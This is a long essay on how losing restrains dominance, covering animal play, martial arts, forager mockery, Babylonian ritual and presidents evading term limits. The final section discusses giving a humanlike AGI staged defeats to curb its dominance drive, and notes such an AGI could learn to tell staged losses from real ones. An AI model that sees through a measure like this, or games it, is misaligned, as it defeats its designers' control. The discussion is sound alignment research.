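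One way a rat gives its play partner a better chance of winning is by standing unsteadily. When it has pinned its partner, it usually keeps its hind feet on the ground, and the lower rat's counterattacks succeed about 30 per cent of the time. Sometimes it stands on its partner's belly with all four paws instead. It then loses its footing when the partner squirms, and counterattacks succeed more than 70 per cent of the time. Researchers call this kind of behaviour *self-handicapping*.

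*Play fighting revisited* (2024), a review from the University of Lethbridge, describes other ways animals share wins. Degus, which are South American rodents, kick as hard in play as in real fights, but after a good kick the playful degu waits for its partner to recover instead of running in to bite. Young Visayan warty pigs play-fight without restraint until one runs away or submits. In about 30 per cent of those cases, the loser then attacks the winner.

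Biologists once proposed a "50:50 rule" that each play partner should win about half the time. Essler, Cafazzo and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Play Behavior in Wolves* on two groups of six hand-raised puppies in Austria, filming them first among themselves and then with adults. They counted offensive moves, such as chasing and biting, against self-handicapping ones, such as dropping to the ground. The adults attacked more and handicapped themselves less than the puppies did, even though they could give ground at the least risk. Pairs of puppies played more equally. The scoring may explain part of the gap between adults and puppies, because the researchers counted licking the partner's muzzle as self-handicapping, and a puppy might do that to an adult out of submission.

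Other species differ. Essler and colleagues cite work in which adult male squirrel monkeys played less roughly with females they always dominated, and let those females reverse roles more often. The same researchers also cite young gorillas that hit a playmate and then ran away, possibly so the playmate couldn't hit back.

In a 2017 lecture, the psychologist Jordan Peterson made the popular claim that a small rat will refuse to play with a larger one unless it wins at least 30 per cent of the time, and he credited the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. *Tickling Rats in the Name of Science*, from Human Progress, reviewed Panksepp's papers on rat play and found no evidence for the refusal. Panksepp had reported that the dominant rat, usually about 10 per cent larger, pins its partner about 70 per cent of the time. *Crying With Laughter*, a paper on how to tickle laboratory rats, similarly reports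 role reversals in roughly 30 per cent of play fights among juveniles.

These numbers describe how rats play. To find a minimum, an experimenter would have to vary the weaker rat's share of wins and see when it stopped playing. The weaker claim has better support, since the Lethbridge review reports that completely one-sided play relationships are unstable.

The stronger animal probably lets the weaker one win at times because it wants to keep playing and its partner can leave. Rats in a group will cross the enclosure to reach a favourite playmate, and Human Progress reports that a rat injured by a playmate is much less likely to play with it again. A bully would therefore run short of partners. A ruler doesn't have this reason to let subjects win if they can't leave.

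Losing in play does not seem to stop an animal from becoming dominant. *Play-fighting in Male Norway Rats*, an amateur website's summary of research by Pellis and Pellis, reports that in a pair of young males, the one that starts fewer playful attacks later becomes the dominant adult. If the summary is right, the rats' roles in play already reflect which one will become dominant, and taking turns does not change that.

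Rats that grow up without playmates develop differently. Play with peers between about four and six weeks of age influences the medial prefrontal cortex, where more activity helps a mouse win contests, and the social skills that depend on this region. Isolation deprives a young rat of much besides play, so researchers can partly separate the effects by housing it with an adult, which provides company but plays much less. These studies also suggest that the lack of play with peers contributes to the differences.

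It is less clear what rats deprived of play fail to learn. Rats without a cortex still reverse roles as often as other rats, but the cortex seems to matter for adjusting to a partner's skill and status. A rat deprived of play may therefore grow up clumsy with others rather than domineering. The Lethbridge review mentions two researchers who watched young rhesus monkeys play in the same population. One concluded that the monkeys were rehearsing for combat, and the other that they were learning to get along. The review considers the combat theory wrong or at best incomplete, which is reassuring because play that mainly produced better fighters would be unlikely to restrain them.

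### Sparring and martial arts

Fighters who spar practise on each other with limited force, and the stronger one often holds back so that both can learn. In principle, sparring should give a fighter an accurate sense of his own ability, because he faces many opponents at little risk. It should also teach control, since a partner who keeps getting hurt will stop turning up, and make losing easier to bear, because a bad round in training has no consequences.

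Sparring can give a boxer an accurate estimate of his own ability only if his partners really try. A boxer who has won ten fights against carefully chosen opponents can learn a lot from sparring with a heavier man who doesn't work for him. If he pays his sparring partners and dismisses the ones who embarrass him, he may come away more confident than before.

The best-known evidence on martial arts concerns aggression in young people. In *Reducing aggression with martial arts* (2017), Harwood, Lavidor and Rassovsky combined 12 studies of 507 people aged six to 18. According to The Psychologist, they started with about 300 papers and kept only those with a control group and valid measures of aggression, violence, anger or hostility. Eleven of the 12 studies favoured martial arts.

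In the nine studies that tested a programme or followed participants over time, the average effect was 0.65 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 1.03). If this is a difference in standard deviations and the scores follow bell curves, the average child who trained was less aggressive than about 74 per cent of those who did not. At the lower end of the interval, the figure would be 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that would mean no difference between the groups.

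Other reviews are less encouraging. *Martial arts participation and externalizing behavior in juveniles* (2016) also combined 12 studies, but with 5,949 young people, and found no overall relation between martial arts and "externalizing" behaviour, which includes aggression. Its studies averaged about 500 participants each, compared with about 42 in Harwood's. Small studies are often published because they found an effect, so the 2016 review deserves more weight on this point, although a survey of young people who chose to train may not show what a good programme would do. Another meta-analysis, *The effect of martial arts training on mental health outcomes*, found an effect on aggression close to zero, at 0.022, with an interval from −0.191 to 0.236.

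*Aggression in crime and sports* reports older work which found that students with higher belts were less aggressive. Years of training may have calmed them. The more aggressive students may just as well have got bored or fallen out with the instructor and left before they earned a high belt.

Even if Harwood and colleagues are right, their result doesn't show that losing caused the improvement. A martial arts class also has rules, etiquette and an instructor whom students are expected to obey, all of which *Martial arts training and aggressive behavior in children and adolescents* stresses in its review. A researcher could separate these influences by teaching two groups the same classes but letting only one spar. The study would also need to measure the desire for dominance instead of aggression, because a boy can stop hitting his classmates and still want to control them.

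### Mocking the successful

The anthropologist Richard Lee spent several years studying the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert who call themselves the Ju/'hoansi. In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, Lee (1969) describes buying an ox of about 1,200 pounds for their Christmas feast, to thank them for their help. For days people told him that it was a bag of bones, that nobody would have the strength to dance and that the shortage of meat might start a fight. Lee looked for a second animal, lost his temper a few times and considered spending Christmas alone in the bush. When the butchers cut into the ox, they found about two inches of fat, and everyone but Lee rolled on the ground laughing.

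Lee asked why they had done it, and a man called /gaugo explained that hunters get the same treatment. A hunter who has killed something big must come home, sit down in silence and, when someone asks, say that he saw only "a little tiny one". The people who go to fetch the meat then complain about having to carry such a miserable carcass, and the hunter has to agree with them. Another man, Tomazo, told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that "someday his pride will make him kill somebody". Tomazo said that by calling the young man's meat worthless, "we cool his heart and make him gentle".

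Tomazo's theory is close to the loop in which success feeds dominance, and he proposed to interrupt it at the first few successes. But it is a theory. The insults Lee describes at first hand are the ones aimed at his own ox, and he learned how the !Kung treat hunters from Tomazo, /gaugo and a Tswana man who had grown up among them. He added an interpretation of his own, that the !Kung were teaching him that no gift is wholly generous. Nobody measured whether hunters became gentler. (One of the men who complained about the ox had a nickname meaning "spear", because he had speared a man to death thirty years earlier.)

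The mockery may not do much to lower a hunter's opinion of his own hunting. When a hunter says he saw only something tiny, /gaugo told Lee, "I smile to myself", knowing that the man has killed something big. The hunter presumably knows it too. On this reading, he loses the chance to turn a good kill into authority, since he can't boast about it and everyone eats the meat anyway.

Such a joke also depends on everyone joining in. Lee was the only source of tobacco for a thousand square miles. He had sometimes cut off individuals who did not cooperate, but he could hardly cut off everybody at once. The joke hurt his pride but left him in control of the tobacco.

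The anthropologist Christopher Boehm compared reports on many small societies and developed a general theory of such customs. He argued that foraging groups stay equal because ordinary members band together and dominate anyone who tries to dominate them, which he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. They may begin by criticizing and ridiculing the person. If that fails, they may ignore his orders, move away from him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Ethnographers reported these sanctions, but the idea that they all serve one purpose, and that they explain why these groups have no strong chiefs, is Boehm's interpretation.

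If he is right, ridicule may work partly because something worse can follow. A hunter who ignores the laughter risks losing the people he depends on, while a president with an army can ignore it at much less risk, or arrest whoever started it.

Owen and Davidson nevertheless thought humour could help even heads of government. Jarrett reports that they named humour and cynicism as protections against hubris, and wrote that nothing can replace self-control, modesty, "the ability to be laughed at" and the ability to listen to advisers. They offered this as advice and placed their most immediate hope in political systems, such as the American two-term limit. Humour may not actually protect leaders, however. Owen and Davidson count contempt for criticism among the signs of hubris syndrome, so a leader who can still laugh at himself may simply not have developed it. Losing that ability would still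 be a useful warning.

Mockery can show a leader that he is less grand than he thinks, but a candid adviser can tell him that his army will run out of food in November. This corrects his self-estimate directly, before a defeat does. But advisers usually depend on the leader for their jobs, and an insecure leader who wants control may sideline the ablest of them, as in Maner and Mead's experiments. An adviser is safer if the leader can't easily dismiss him, or if several advisers say the same thing together, as the !Kung did about the ox.

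### Slapping the king of Babylon

*The Babylonian Akītu Festival and the Ritual Humiliation of the King* (Mirelman, 2022) describes how the high priest was supposed to slap the king at the spring new-year festival in ancient Babylon. On the fifth day, the priest led the king into the temple of Marduk, the city's chief god, and took away his sceptre, loop, mace and crown. He struck the king on the cheek, pulled him by the ears before the god's statue and made him kneel. The king then declared that he had not sinned, destroyed Babylon or struck the cheek of its privileged citizens. The priest assured him that Marduk would support his kingship and destroy his enemies, gave him back his regalia and slapped him again. If the king wept, it meant that the god was content, and if he didn't, that an enemy would bring him down.

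The only surviving account of this rite is on tablets from the late first millennium BC, when Persians, Macedonians and then Parthians ruled the city. Mirelman (2021), in *Lament and Ritual Weeping in the "Negative Confession"*, reports that two specialists, Jursa and Debourse, think the rite may never have taken place. In their view, priests under foreign rule wrote the account to assert their own importance. Mirelman thinks the priests reworked an older pattern. In the autumn festival, known from earlier Assyrian tablets, the king gave up his regalia, spent the night in a "prison" made of reeds and got everything back in the morning.

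Scholars disagree about whether the king lost his regalia in the spring rite. Sallaberger and Schmidt noticed that the words for the loop and mace normally refer to the insignia of gods, and concluded that these belonged to Marduk. On their reading, the king was humiliated but kept his regalia. Mirelman rejects their conclusion because of the parallel with the autumn festival.

Scholars also dispute the purpose of the rite. Pongratz-Leisten argues that it helped the elites keep the king in check. Mirelman accepts this as one late aspect of it, but regards the rite mainly as a second coronation, which renewed the king's claim to rule. Sommer's *The Babylonian Akitu Festival* reports a more cynical suggestion by the historian of religion J. Z. Smith, that the festival as a whole was propaganda for the legitimacy of Babylon's foreign rulers.

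### When the ruler gets his power back

A king who goes through this every spring expects to get his crown back, so getting it back gives him no reason to revise his self-estimate. His tears aren't evidence of humility either, because, as Mirelman points out, the slap was meant to produce them physically, and Babylonians treated ritual weeping as a performance for the god, not as a sign of what the weeper felt. The king may have left more confident than he arrived, because the rite ended with a promise of divine support. Winning again helped defeated mice recover, and the king similarly got his crown back before the ceremony ended, presumably within an hour or so.

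In Mirelman's account, the priest returns the crown before he checks for tears, so even a king who doesn't cry leaves with his regalia, and only the god can punish him. The rite could have limited the king's opportunity if the priest had been able to keep the crown. The people of Babylon also learned nothing from the ceremony about how their king ought to behave, since only the king, the priest and the statue were present.

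The Ndembu of what is now Zambia publicly humbled their chiefs. The anthropologist Victor Turner described how, on the night before his installation, a chief-elect sat in a small hut of leaves, wearing a ragged cloth, while a ritual official called him selfish and bad-tempered. Anyone he had wronged could then insult him at length. He had to sit with his head bowed, and he was not supposed to hold any of it against them later. Turner interpreted this as a stage between two ranks, in which the future chief had no rank and learned that he would hold the office for the good of everyone.

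That lesson is Turner's interpretation, and one bad night may not have taught it to every chief. The ban on revenge is a more promising brake. It let people complain in front of one another, so a chief who later punished one of them would be breaking a rule everyone knew. But the ritual came only once, before the chief had any successes in office to be proud of, and the ban could work only if people were prepared to enforce it.

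Rituals like these can both confirm a ruler's rank and restrain him. Only a king could recite the Babylonian declaration, so reciting it marked him as king. It also named things that a king must not do, and he could not complete the rite without the priests. Mirelman leaves open whether the rite shows that the king's power was limited or that even an absolute ruler needs an elite's support. In either case, the restraint would have come from what the priests could do to a king they had turned against, and the slap would have reminded him of that.

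The career of Nabonidus, the last native king of Babylon, suggests that a king could miss the new-year festival for years without losing his throne. He spent about ten years in Arabia in the middle of the sixth century BC, and a Babylonian chronicle records year after year that the king did not come and the festival did not take place. Nobody knows whether the festival included the ritual slapping of the king in his day. If it did, he avoided it by staying away, and he remained king until the Persians took the city in 539 BC.

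## How presidents get around term limits and what stops them

A president nearing his term limit can try to change the rule that requires him to leave. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg and colleagues (2020) looked for every such attempt between 2000 and 2018. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when a president was due to reach the end of his permitted time. About a third of the presidents who reached that point tried to stay, and outside the world's strongest democracies about half did. Roughly two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

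The survey contains sixty attempts, only about a quarter of 234, and the constitutional lawyers Dixon and Landau (2020) also give the figure as a quarter in *Constitutional End Games*. The two figures probably differ because some presidents died, resigned or lost power before their time was up. Neither figure measures how many presidents wanted to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to, but he didn't try because he knew he would fail, so the survey doesn't count him. The limit seems to have removed his opportunity to stay without changing his wish to.

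Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. In all 60, the leaders amended the constitution, replaced it or found judges to reinterpret it, rather than simply ignoring it as a few earlier presidents had. Mamadou Tandja of Niger fits this description less well. In 2009 he dissolved parliament, replaced the constitutional court and ruled by decree, citing an emergency power that required parliament's approval, but he still held a referendum and had a new constitution written.

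### Five ways to stay

Versteeg and colleagues sorted the attempts into five routes.

| Route | Attempts with this as the main route | Successes | Times used as a second route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Writing a new constitution that restarts the count | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Installing a controllable successor | 6 | 2 | 1 |
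| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 9 |

The published study's introduction gives 66 per cent for amendment and 44 per cent for the other four routes together. These add up to more than 100 per cent because some presidents combined two routes and count under both. All nine attempts that combined routes succeeded.

*Amendment* is legally the safest way for a president to get around a term limit. In 2015, about 3.6 million of Rwanda's roughly six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Parliament agreed, and the official result of the referendum that followed was 98.9 per cent in favour. Kagame waited until after the vote to announce that he would run, telling Rwandans, "I can only accept." The amendment gave him alone one extra seven-year term, after which he could serve two five-year terms under the new general rule and stay in office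 until 2034.

All sixteen presidents who proposed abolishing their term limit succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for just one more term failed. Presidents who already control parliament can propose abolition, and those who ask for a single term probably do so because they are weaker. The results therefore don't show that asking for more improves a president's chances.

A *new constitution* can restart the count of a president's terms. When Evo Morales won Bolivia's presidency in 2005, the constitution allowed a second five-year term only after a five-year break. The 2009 constitution allowed two terms in a row. In 2013 Bolivia's constitutional court decided that his first term did not count because he had served it under the old constitution, and in 2014 he won what was officially his second term. The perfect success rate for this route needs qualifying, since Abdoulaye Wade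 of Senegal won the same argument in court in 2012 but then lost the election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre.

Few presidents seem to replace a constitution just to stay in office, since an elected assembly is hard to control. Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe and got one with the country's first presidential term limits.

Morales also used the *courts*. In 2016 he narrowly lost a referendum on letting him stand yet again. The next year Bolivia's constitutional tribunal removed the limit anyway, holding that it violated the human right to take part in politics. It also said the drafters had never really wanted term limits, although they had put them in four articles. Nicaragua's supreme court had done much the same for Daniel Ortega in 2009, partly on the ground that barring him from re-election would cause his "political death". The one failure was in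 Guyana, where a private citizen sued on behalf of a former president and lost in a regional court that the country's politicians did not control.

A president who picks a *controllable successor* obeys the constitution but hopes to keep governing through that person. Daniel arap Moi had led Kenya since 1978 when he reached his term limit in 2002. He chose Uhuru Kenyatta, who was in his early forties and new to politics, because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". The senior colleagues he had passed over left the party and joined the opposition, which won both the presidency and parliament. Only two of the six presidents who tried to govern through a successor succeeded. One of them, Heydar Aliyev of Azerbaijan, was already very ill and died less than two months after his son took over.

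*Delaying elections* requires a crisis bad enough to make the delay believable. Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the year President José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave office. His government kept postponing the presidential election, claiming the country was not ready, until a new constitution reset his term count in 2010, and he stayed until 2017. Most presidents could expect to gain only a year or two this way, and few would want the instability that makes it possible.

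These success rates don't show how well a route would work for a particular president, because several rest on a handful of cases and presidents mostly try the routes they expect to succeed.

### Who makes a president leave

In twelve of the fifteen failed attempts to amend term limits, the president met unexpected resistance. Four of the twelve presidents backed down quickly. The other eight pressed on, often by harassing and intimidating their opponents.

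In Malawi, Bakili Muluzi bribed politicians, banned some public gatherings and used his party's youth militia to frighten critics. His proposal to abolish the term limit still fell three votes short in parliament in July 2002, with eight members of his own party voting against it. He then proposed allowing just one more term, which should have been easier to pass. But by then churches, students, foreign donors and opposition parties opposed him, as did some businessmen who hoped to win more government contracts under someone else. The second bill never got out of committee.

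By 2014, Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso had held power for 27 years and seemed to have the votes he needed. Then tens of thousands of people protested and burned down the parliament building, and the army made him resign. In 2017, protesters in Paraguay set fire to the Congress, and President Horacio Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he would not run again.

To explain why experienced politicians misjudged their chances so badly, Versteeg and colleagues point to what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, in which people who are afraid of a ruler tell him, and pollsters, that they support him. A small protest can then grow very fast, as people find out how many others had been pretending. A president who has frightened his critics into silence therefore has poor information about his own strength, and overestimating it can lead him to try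 to evade term limits and end his career in the process.

A clear term limit helps a president's opponents. Trade unions, bishops and rival parties may disagree about nearly everything else, but they can all tell when his time in office is supposed to end. This resembles Boehm's account of foragers banding together against a would-be chief, except that some of the president's opponents want his position themselves. Ambitious colleagues may support a leader for years and still object when he blocks their only remaining promotion. In Nigeria and Zambia, the president's own party turned against him.

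Courts did much less to stop presidents. They helped the president in some way in 30 per cent of the successful attempts, and only one national court, Colombia's constitutional court, held a president to his limit. In 2010 it struck down a planned referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe. The court found faults in the procedure by seven votes to two. It also held, by five to four, that the change would amount to replacing the constitution, which only a constitutional assembly could do. Uribe stepped down, although his approval was as high as 90 per cent in some reports.

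Niger's constitutional court tried to stop Tandja in 2009, and he dismissed the judges. Unions went on strike, foreign governments cut off aid, and in February 2010 the army removed him. But armies don't reliably protect constitutions. The Honduran army expelled President Manuel Zelaya in 2009 on the suspicion that he meant to stay in office. In 2015 the Honduran supreme court abolished the one-term limit, and Juan Orlando Hernández, then president, used the ruling to run again.

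A court may be more willing to enforce term limits against a leader who no longer controls it. Morales lost the Bolivian presidency after a disputed election in 2019, mass protests and a call from the army for him to resign. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that nobody has a human right to indefinite re-election. In 2023 Bolivia's constitutional tribunal reversed its earlier ruling and said that a president could serve only two terms, and the electoral authorities kept Morales off the ballot in 2025. That makes two national courts that have held a popular leader to a limit, but Morales was no longer in office to replace the judges.

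### Raising the number of votes

If presidents mostly escape term limits by amending the constitution, making amendment harder seems the obvious remedy. Dixon and Landau report that in five of fifteen successful cases in Africa, parliament could change the limit by much the same procedure as an ordinary law. Burundi required the support of four-fifths of parliament, and President Pierre Nkurunziza fell one vote short.

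He then went to the constitutional court and argued that his first term did not count, because parliament had chosen him for it and the limit applied only to presidents elected by the people. The court agreed. Its vice-president, who had refused to sign, fled to Rwanda and said that judges had received death threats. Nkurunziza won again in 2015, amid deadly protests and a failed coup. The four-fifths rule had worked as written, but it did not stop him. Dixon and Landau warn that a strict rule on amendment can encourage presidents to look for a way round it.

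Whether a parliament's two chambers vote on constitutional amendments together or separately may matter as much as the size of the majority required. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) compares countries with each rule among those that became democratic in the wave that began in the 1970s. An example of why the rule could matter comes from *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011), which describes a 2009 plan in the Philippines to have the 278 members of the House and the 23 senators vote as one body. At the time, many people suspected President Gloria Arroyo of wanting to stay in office. The constitution requires the votes of three-quarters of the members of Congress. In a joint vote that is 226 people, and the House could supply them all. In separate votes, six senators could have blocked the change. Arroyo left office on time in 2010.

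A second chamber is a safeguard only if the president doesn't control it too, and some countries don't have one. El Salvador used to require one legislature to approve a constitutional amendment and the next elected legislature to ratify it. In January 2025 President Nayib Bukele's party, which held nearly all the seats, finished changing that rule so that a single legislature could do both. In one day at the end of July, the party abolished the limit on re-election and lengthened the presidential term from five years to six. Bukele was already in a second consecutive term, which the constitution had seemed to forbid. Judges chosen by his party had ruled in 2021 that he could stand again.

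Togo's 2024 constitution kept a term limit on the presidency but made the office largely ceremonial. It gave the president's powers to a president of the council of ministers, whom parliament chooses and who faces no term limit. Faure Gnassingbé, president since 2005, moved into the new post in May 2025. This route doesn't fit neatly into any of the five.

### A limit that allows a return

Dixon and Landau think lifetime limits create an "end game" problem. A president who can never return to office is certain to lose his power and privileges when he leaves, and gains at most a better reputation. He may also face prosecution or lose his property once he can no longer protect himself. In an established party, colleagues who want their turn would push him out, but in a fragile democracy the party may exist mainly to support him, and its members may expect to lose elections without him.

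They therefore prefer a consecutive limit, which makes the president leave but lets him run again later. He has a reason to leave peacefully, because he can hope to return. While he is away, other politicians in his party can build their reputations, and voters may discover that they can manage without him. If he does run again, he no longer has the advantages of holding office.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on enforcement. Suppose a president values another term at 100 points, expects to lose 60 points if he tries to stay and fails, and has a two-in-three chance of success. Trying to stay is worth two-thirds of 100 minus one-third of 60, or about 47. Under a lifetime limit, leaving is worth nothing to him, so he tries to stay. Under a limit on consecutive terms, he might win the office back later, though he values that later term at only 80 because he would have to wait.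 He will leave if he thinks his chance of returning is better than about 58 per cent (47 divided by 80).

Suppose that protesters and disloyal colleagues cut his chance of staying to one in two. Trying to stay is then worth only 20, and a chance of return just above one in four is enough to make him leave. So a limit on consecutive terms works best where people would also resist an attempt to stay.

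The example leaves out the fear of prosecution, which may be the hardest part to solve. A president who steps down for one term gives his successor several years to put him on trial. The hope of returning won't reassure him much if he expects to spend those years in prison, so he will want to choose his successor himself.

This kind of limit also relies on the leader still wanting power, because he agrees to leave office for a while in the hope of returning. That makes it a poor choice for anyone who fears what he would do once back in office. Time out of office doesn't necessarily weaken a leader. Orbán, who had been removed by voters rather than a term limit, returned in 2010 with more power than before.

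### Ruling through someone else

Russia shows how a leader can obey a limit on consecutive terms and give up very little power. Its constitution barred a third consecutive presidential term. In 2008, after two terms, Vladimir Putin backed Dmitry Medvedev for president and became prime minister. Medvedev had never run for office before and owed his victory to Putin's endorsement. Putin remained the more powerful of the two. He returned to the presidency in 2012, by which time the term had grown from four years to six.

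The prospect of returning got Putin to leave the presidency in 2008, as Dixon and Landau hope a consecutive limit will do. But their argument assumes that other people gain strength while the leader is away, and Putin took most of the presidency's power with him. As his next limit approached, he did not step aside again. Amendments in 2020 restarted his count and allowed him to stay until 2036. A lifetime limit might not have done any better, since a president with that much control could perhaps have amended it in 2008.

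Dixon and Landau accept that shadow presidents are a serious problem for their proposal. They suggest drawing former presidents into non-partisan roles and stopping relatives and close associates from ruling on their behalf. Guatemala already barred a president's close relatives from running. In 2011 President Álvaro Colom's wife, Sandra Torres, divorced him so that she could run, but the courts kept her off the ballot because the divorce was plainly an attempt to get around the rule. Judges can easily identify family ties, but it would be much harder to write a rule that excludes a loyal colleague like Medvedev without also excluding much of the party.

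When a former president tries to keep power through a chosen successor, the best protection may be the successor himself. After Muluzi failed to extend his time in office in Malawi, he picked Bingu wa Mutharika to succeed him, but Mutharika left Muluzi's party within a year of winning the presidency. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan was more careful and kept the chairmanship of the country's security council when he resigned in 2019, but his chosen successor took it from him during the unrest of January 2022. A successor who wins an election and takes over the army and the budget has a growing opportunity to act for himself, and if success feeds dominance, he may also increasingly want to.

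### Making retirement bearable

Using a collection of historical constitutions, Ginsburg and colleagues found no evidence that term limits are associated with the collapse of democracy. They also found that leaders in well-established democracies observe the limits remarkably often. This is more optimistic than the later survey might suggest, but it fits the survey's figures fairly well. If a third of all presidents try to stay past their limits, and half do outside the strongest democracies, attempts within the strongest democracies must be uncommon.

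Whether term limits cause presidents to leave is less clear. From George Washington's retirement in 1797 until 1940, no American president won a third term, although no law prevented one. In countries with strong parties and a habit of changing leaders, most presidents might leave on time with or without a written rule. When Versteeg and colleagues wrote, they knew of no study that had separated the rule's effect from the effects of parties and habit. Failed attempts to get around the limits are better evidence that the limits matter, because in many of them protesters used the constitution to argue that the president had to leave.

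Ginsburg and colleagues also considered alternatives to term limits. A country could change the length of the term, reduce the president's powers, handicap incumbents in elections or make retirement more attractive. They concluded that none of these would be likely to fully replace term limits, partly because a term limit is so clear that people can easily tell when a leader breaks it.

Making retirement attractive could still help term limits work. Many countries give former leaders a pension, staff and bodyguards, and the Ibrahim Prize rewards African leaders who govern well and leave when their constitution requires it. For a president who has stolen or killed, a promise of immunity would be worth more than any of these. Immunity would also let him escape justice, and Dixon and Landau point out that later governments can revoke such guarantees.

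These rewards probably work best on leaders who need little persuading to leave. In Maner and Mead's experiments, the leaders who undermined their rivals were the ones who wanted control, and a prize offers only respect. A retired president can have an office, a driver and awards, but he can't give orders to the army, which is the part of the job some presidents wanted.

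## Giving a humanlike AGI regular defeats

Unlike a president's opponents, who have to deal with whatever ambition he brings to the job, the designers of a brain-like AGI would write its basic motives. They could also choose its opponents and decide how often it loses. Regular defeats might keep its dominance drive low from the start, before it gets used to winning. Whether that would work depends on where the drive comes from.

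### Admiration, fear and getting one's way

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces much of human status-seeking to what he calls *Approval Reward*. He thinks an innate brain circuit makes it pleasant when a friend or someone we admire feels good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. The same reward also leads people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of people they look up to.

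Other writers treat status as the real goal and everything else as a means to it. On their theory, a man who brings his friend Zoe good news enjoys it because Zoe will think more of him afterwards. Byrnes thinks the man enjoys Zoe's being happy with him now. Byrnes concedes that the two theories predict more or less the same behaviour, but the difference could matter to a programmer, who could delete status-seeking and keep norm-following only if status were a separate goal.

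Approval Reward explains why people want admiration better than it explains why they want control. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a separate "drive to feel feared", which makes it rewarding when others submit, as a rat does by rolling onto its back. The two drives roughly match the prestige and dominance motives in Maner and Mead's questionnaire. The brain circuits he proposes for both drives are hypotheses, and Byrnes calls his account of them a bit sketchy and incomplete.

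People also want control for practical reasons. *Social status part 2/2*, another of Byrnes's essays, points out that whoever leads gets to satisfy their own preferences. People also want to lead when they think they know better. A tourist in a dangerous country may want a closer look at a pretty river, but her guide, who knows about the piranhas, should choose the route. A superhuman AGI would almost always be in the guide's position.

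### What a defeat would change

In a talk for the research group EleutherAI, Byrnes divided the brain into two parts. One part, about 96 per cent by volume, starts out knowing nothing useful and learns over a lifetime. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and supplies the rewards that the first part learns from. He finds the same division in AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess. AlphaZero learns its skill, but some ordinary code presumably checks for checkmate. Losing games doesn't change that code, so AlphaZero still gets a reward for checkmate however often it loses.

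By the same reasoning, losing would change what an AGI expects to gain from contests, but not how rewarding it innately finds admiration. Losing at chess would lower its self-estimate, at least for chess, and might weaken its habit of seeking contests. But if it stopped winning admiration at chess, it would have a reason to look for something else that people admire.

Byrnes mentions a possible exception. He thinks a rat's brainstem contains something like a counter of the fights the rat has won. If such a counter also made the next fight more or less appealing, wins and losses would change the innate side of the drive too. Programmers could give an AGI the same mechanism, but they could then lower the counter directly, without the AGI having to lose.

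### How many defeats it would take

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate roughly how often the AGI would have to lose if defeats can weaken only the learned part of its drive.

Let *d* be the strength of the learned drive, between 0 and 1. A win moves it a fraction *a* of the way towards 1, so *d* becomes *d* + *a*(1 − *d*). A loss takes away a fraction *b* of it, so *d* becomes *d* − *bd*. If the AGI loses a share *q* of its contests, the average settles where the two effects balance:

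*d* = *a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + *bq*].

Let *a* be 0.1 and *b* be 0.2, so that a loss counts for twice as much as a win. This assumption favours defeat as a brake, though it fits the finding that loser effects typically outlast winner effects in animals. The last column of the table shows what happens if losses count for only a quarter as much, as they might if the AGI recognises them as staged.

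| Share of contests lost | Average drive, full-strength losses (*b* = 0.2) | Average drive, weakened losses (*b* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| One-third | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Two-thirds | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Occasional defeats lower an AGI's drive very little. An AGI that loses one contest in ten still has a drive of 0.82, and it has to lose a third of its contests for its drive to fall to 0.5.

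The effect also wears off quickly. Starting from 0.33, the level that losing half its contests would produce, 13 wins in a row raise the drive above 0.82. An AGI that entered 200 contests an hour could do that in about four minutes. These numbers are invented, but recovery was also fast in the experiments on mice, where ten laser-assisted wins were enough to restore most fallen leaders.

The designers could avoid this by freezing the drive once it was low, so that later wins had no effect. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a general problem with that. If designers keep correcting an AGI's sense of good and bad, the corrections will eventually stop matching what the designers intended, because the world will have changed. If they stop, the AGI's ideas will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. Byrnes dislikes both options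 but leans towards continuing, as human societies do. For defeats, that would mean arranging losses for as long as the AGI runs.

The model also includes only real contests. Byrnes thinks people get a faint version of Approval Reward just by imagining how they look to others, perhaps 10,000 times a day. Suppose an AGI imagines being admired 100 times between contests, and each time its drive, *d*, moves a thousandth of the way towards 1. Even if the AGI lost every real contest, *d* would stay around 0.3 instead of falling to zero. People who daydream about their triumphs may get over defeats in much the same way.

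### When the agent knows the loss is staged

If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to 1 − *q*, the share of contests the agent wins. This equal case is the prediction-error rule from the mouse experiments. Under this rule, an AGI's self-estimate becomes accurate over time. An AGI that wins 95 per cent of its contests ends up expecting to win 95 per cent, and only repeated staged losses could make it expect less.

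Staging defeats for a humanlike AGI works only if it can't tell staged contests from real ones. If it can, it will learn two estimates of its chance of winning, a low one for staged contests and a high one for everything else. Similarly, the mice that had learned to avoid three stronger strangers kept beating their own cagemates.

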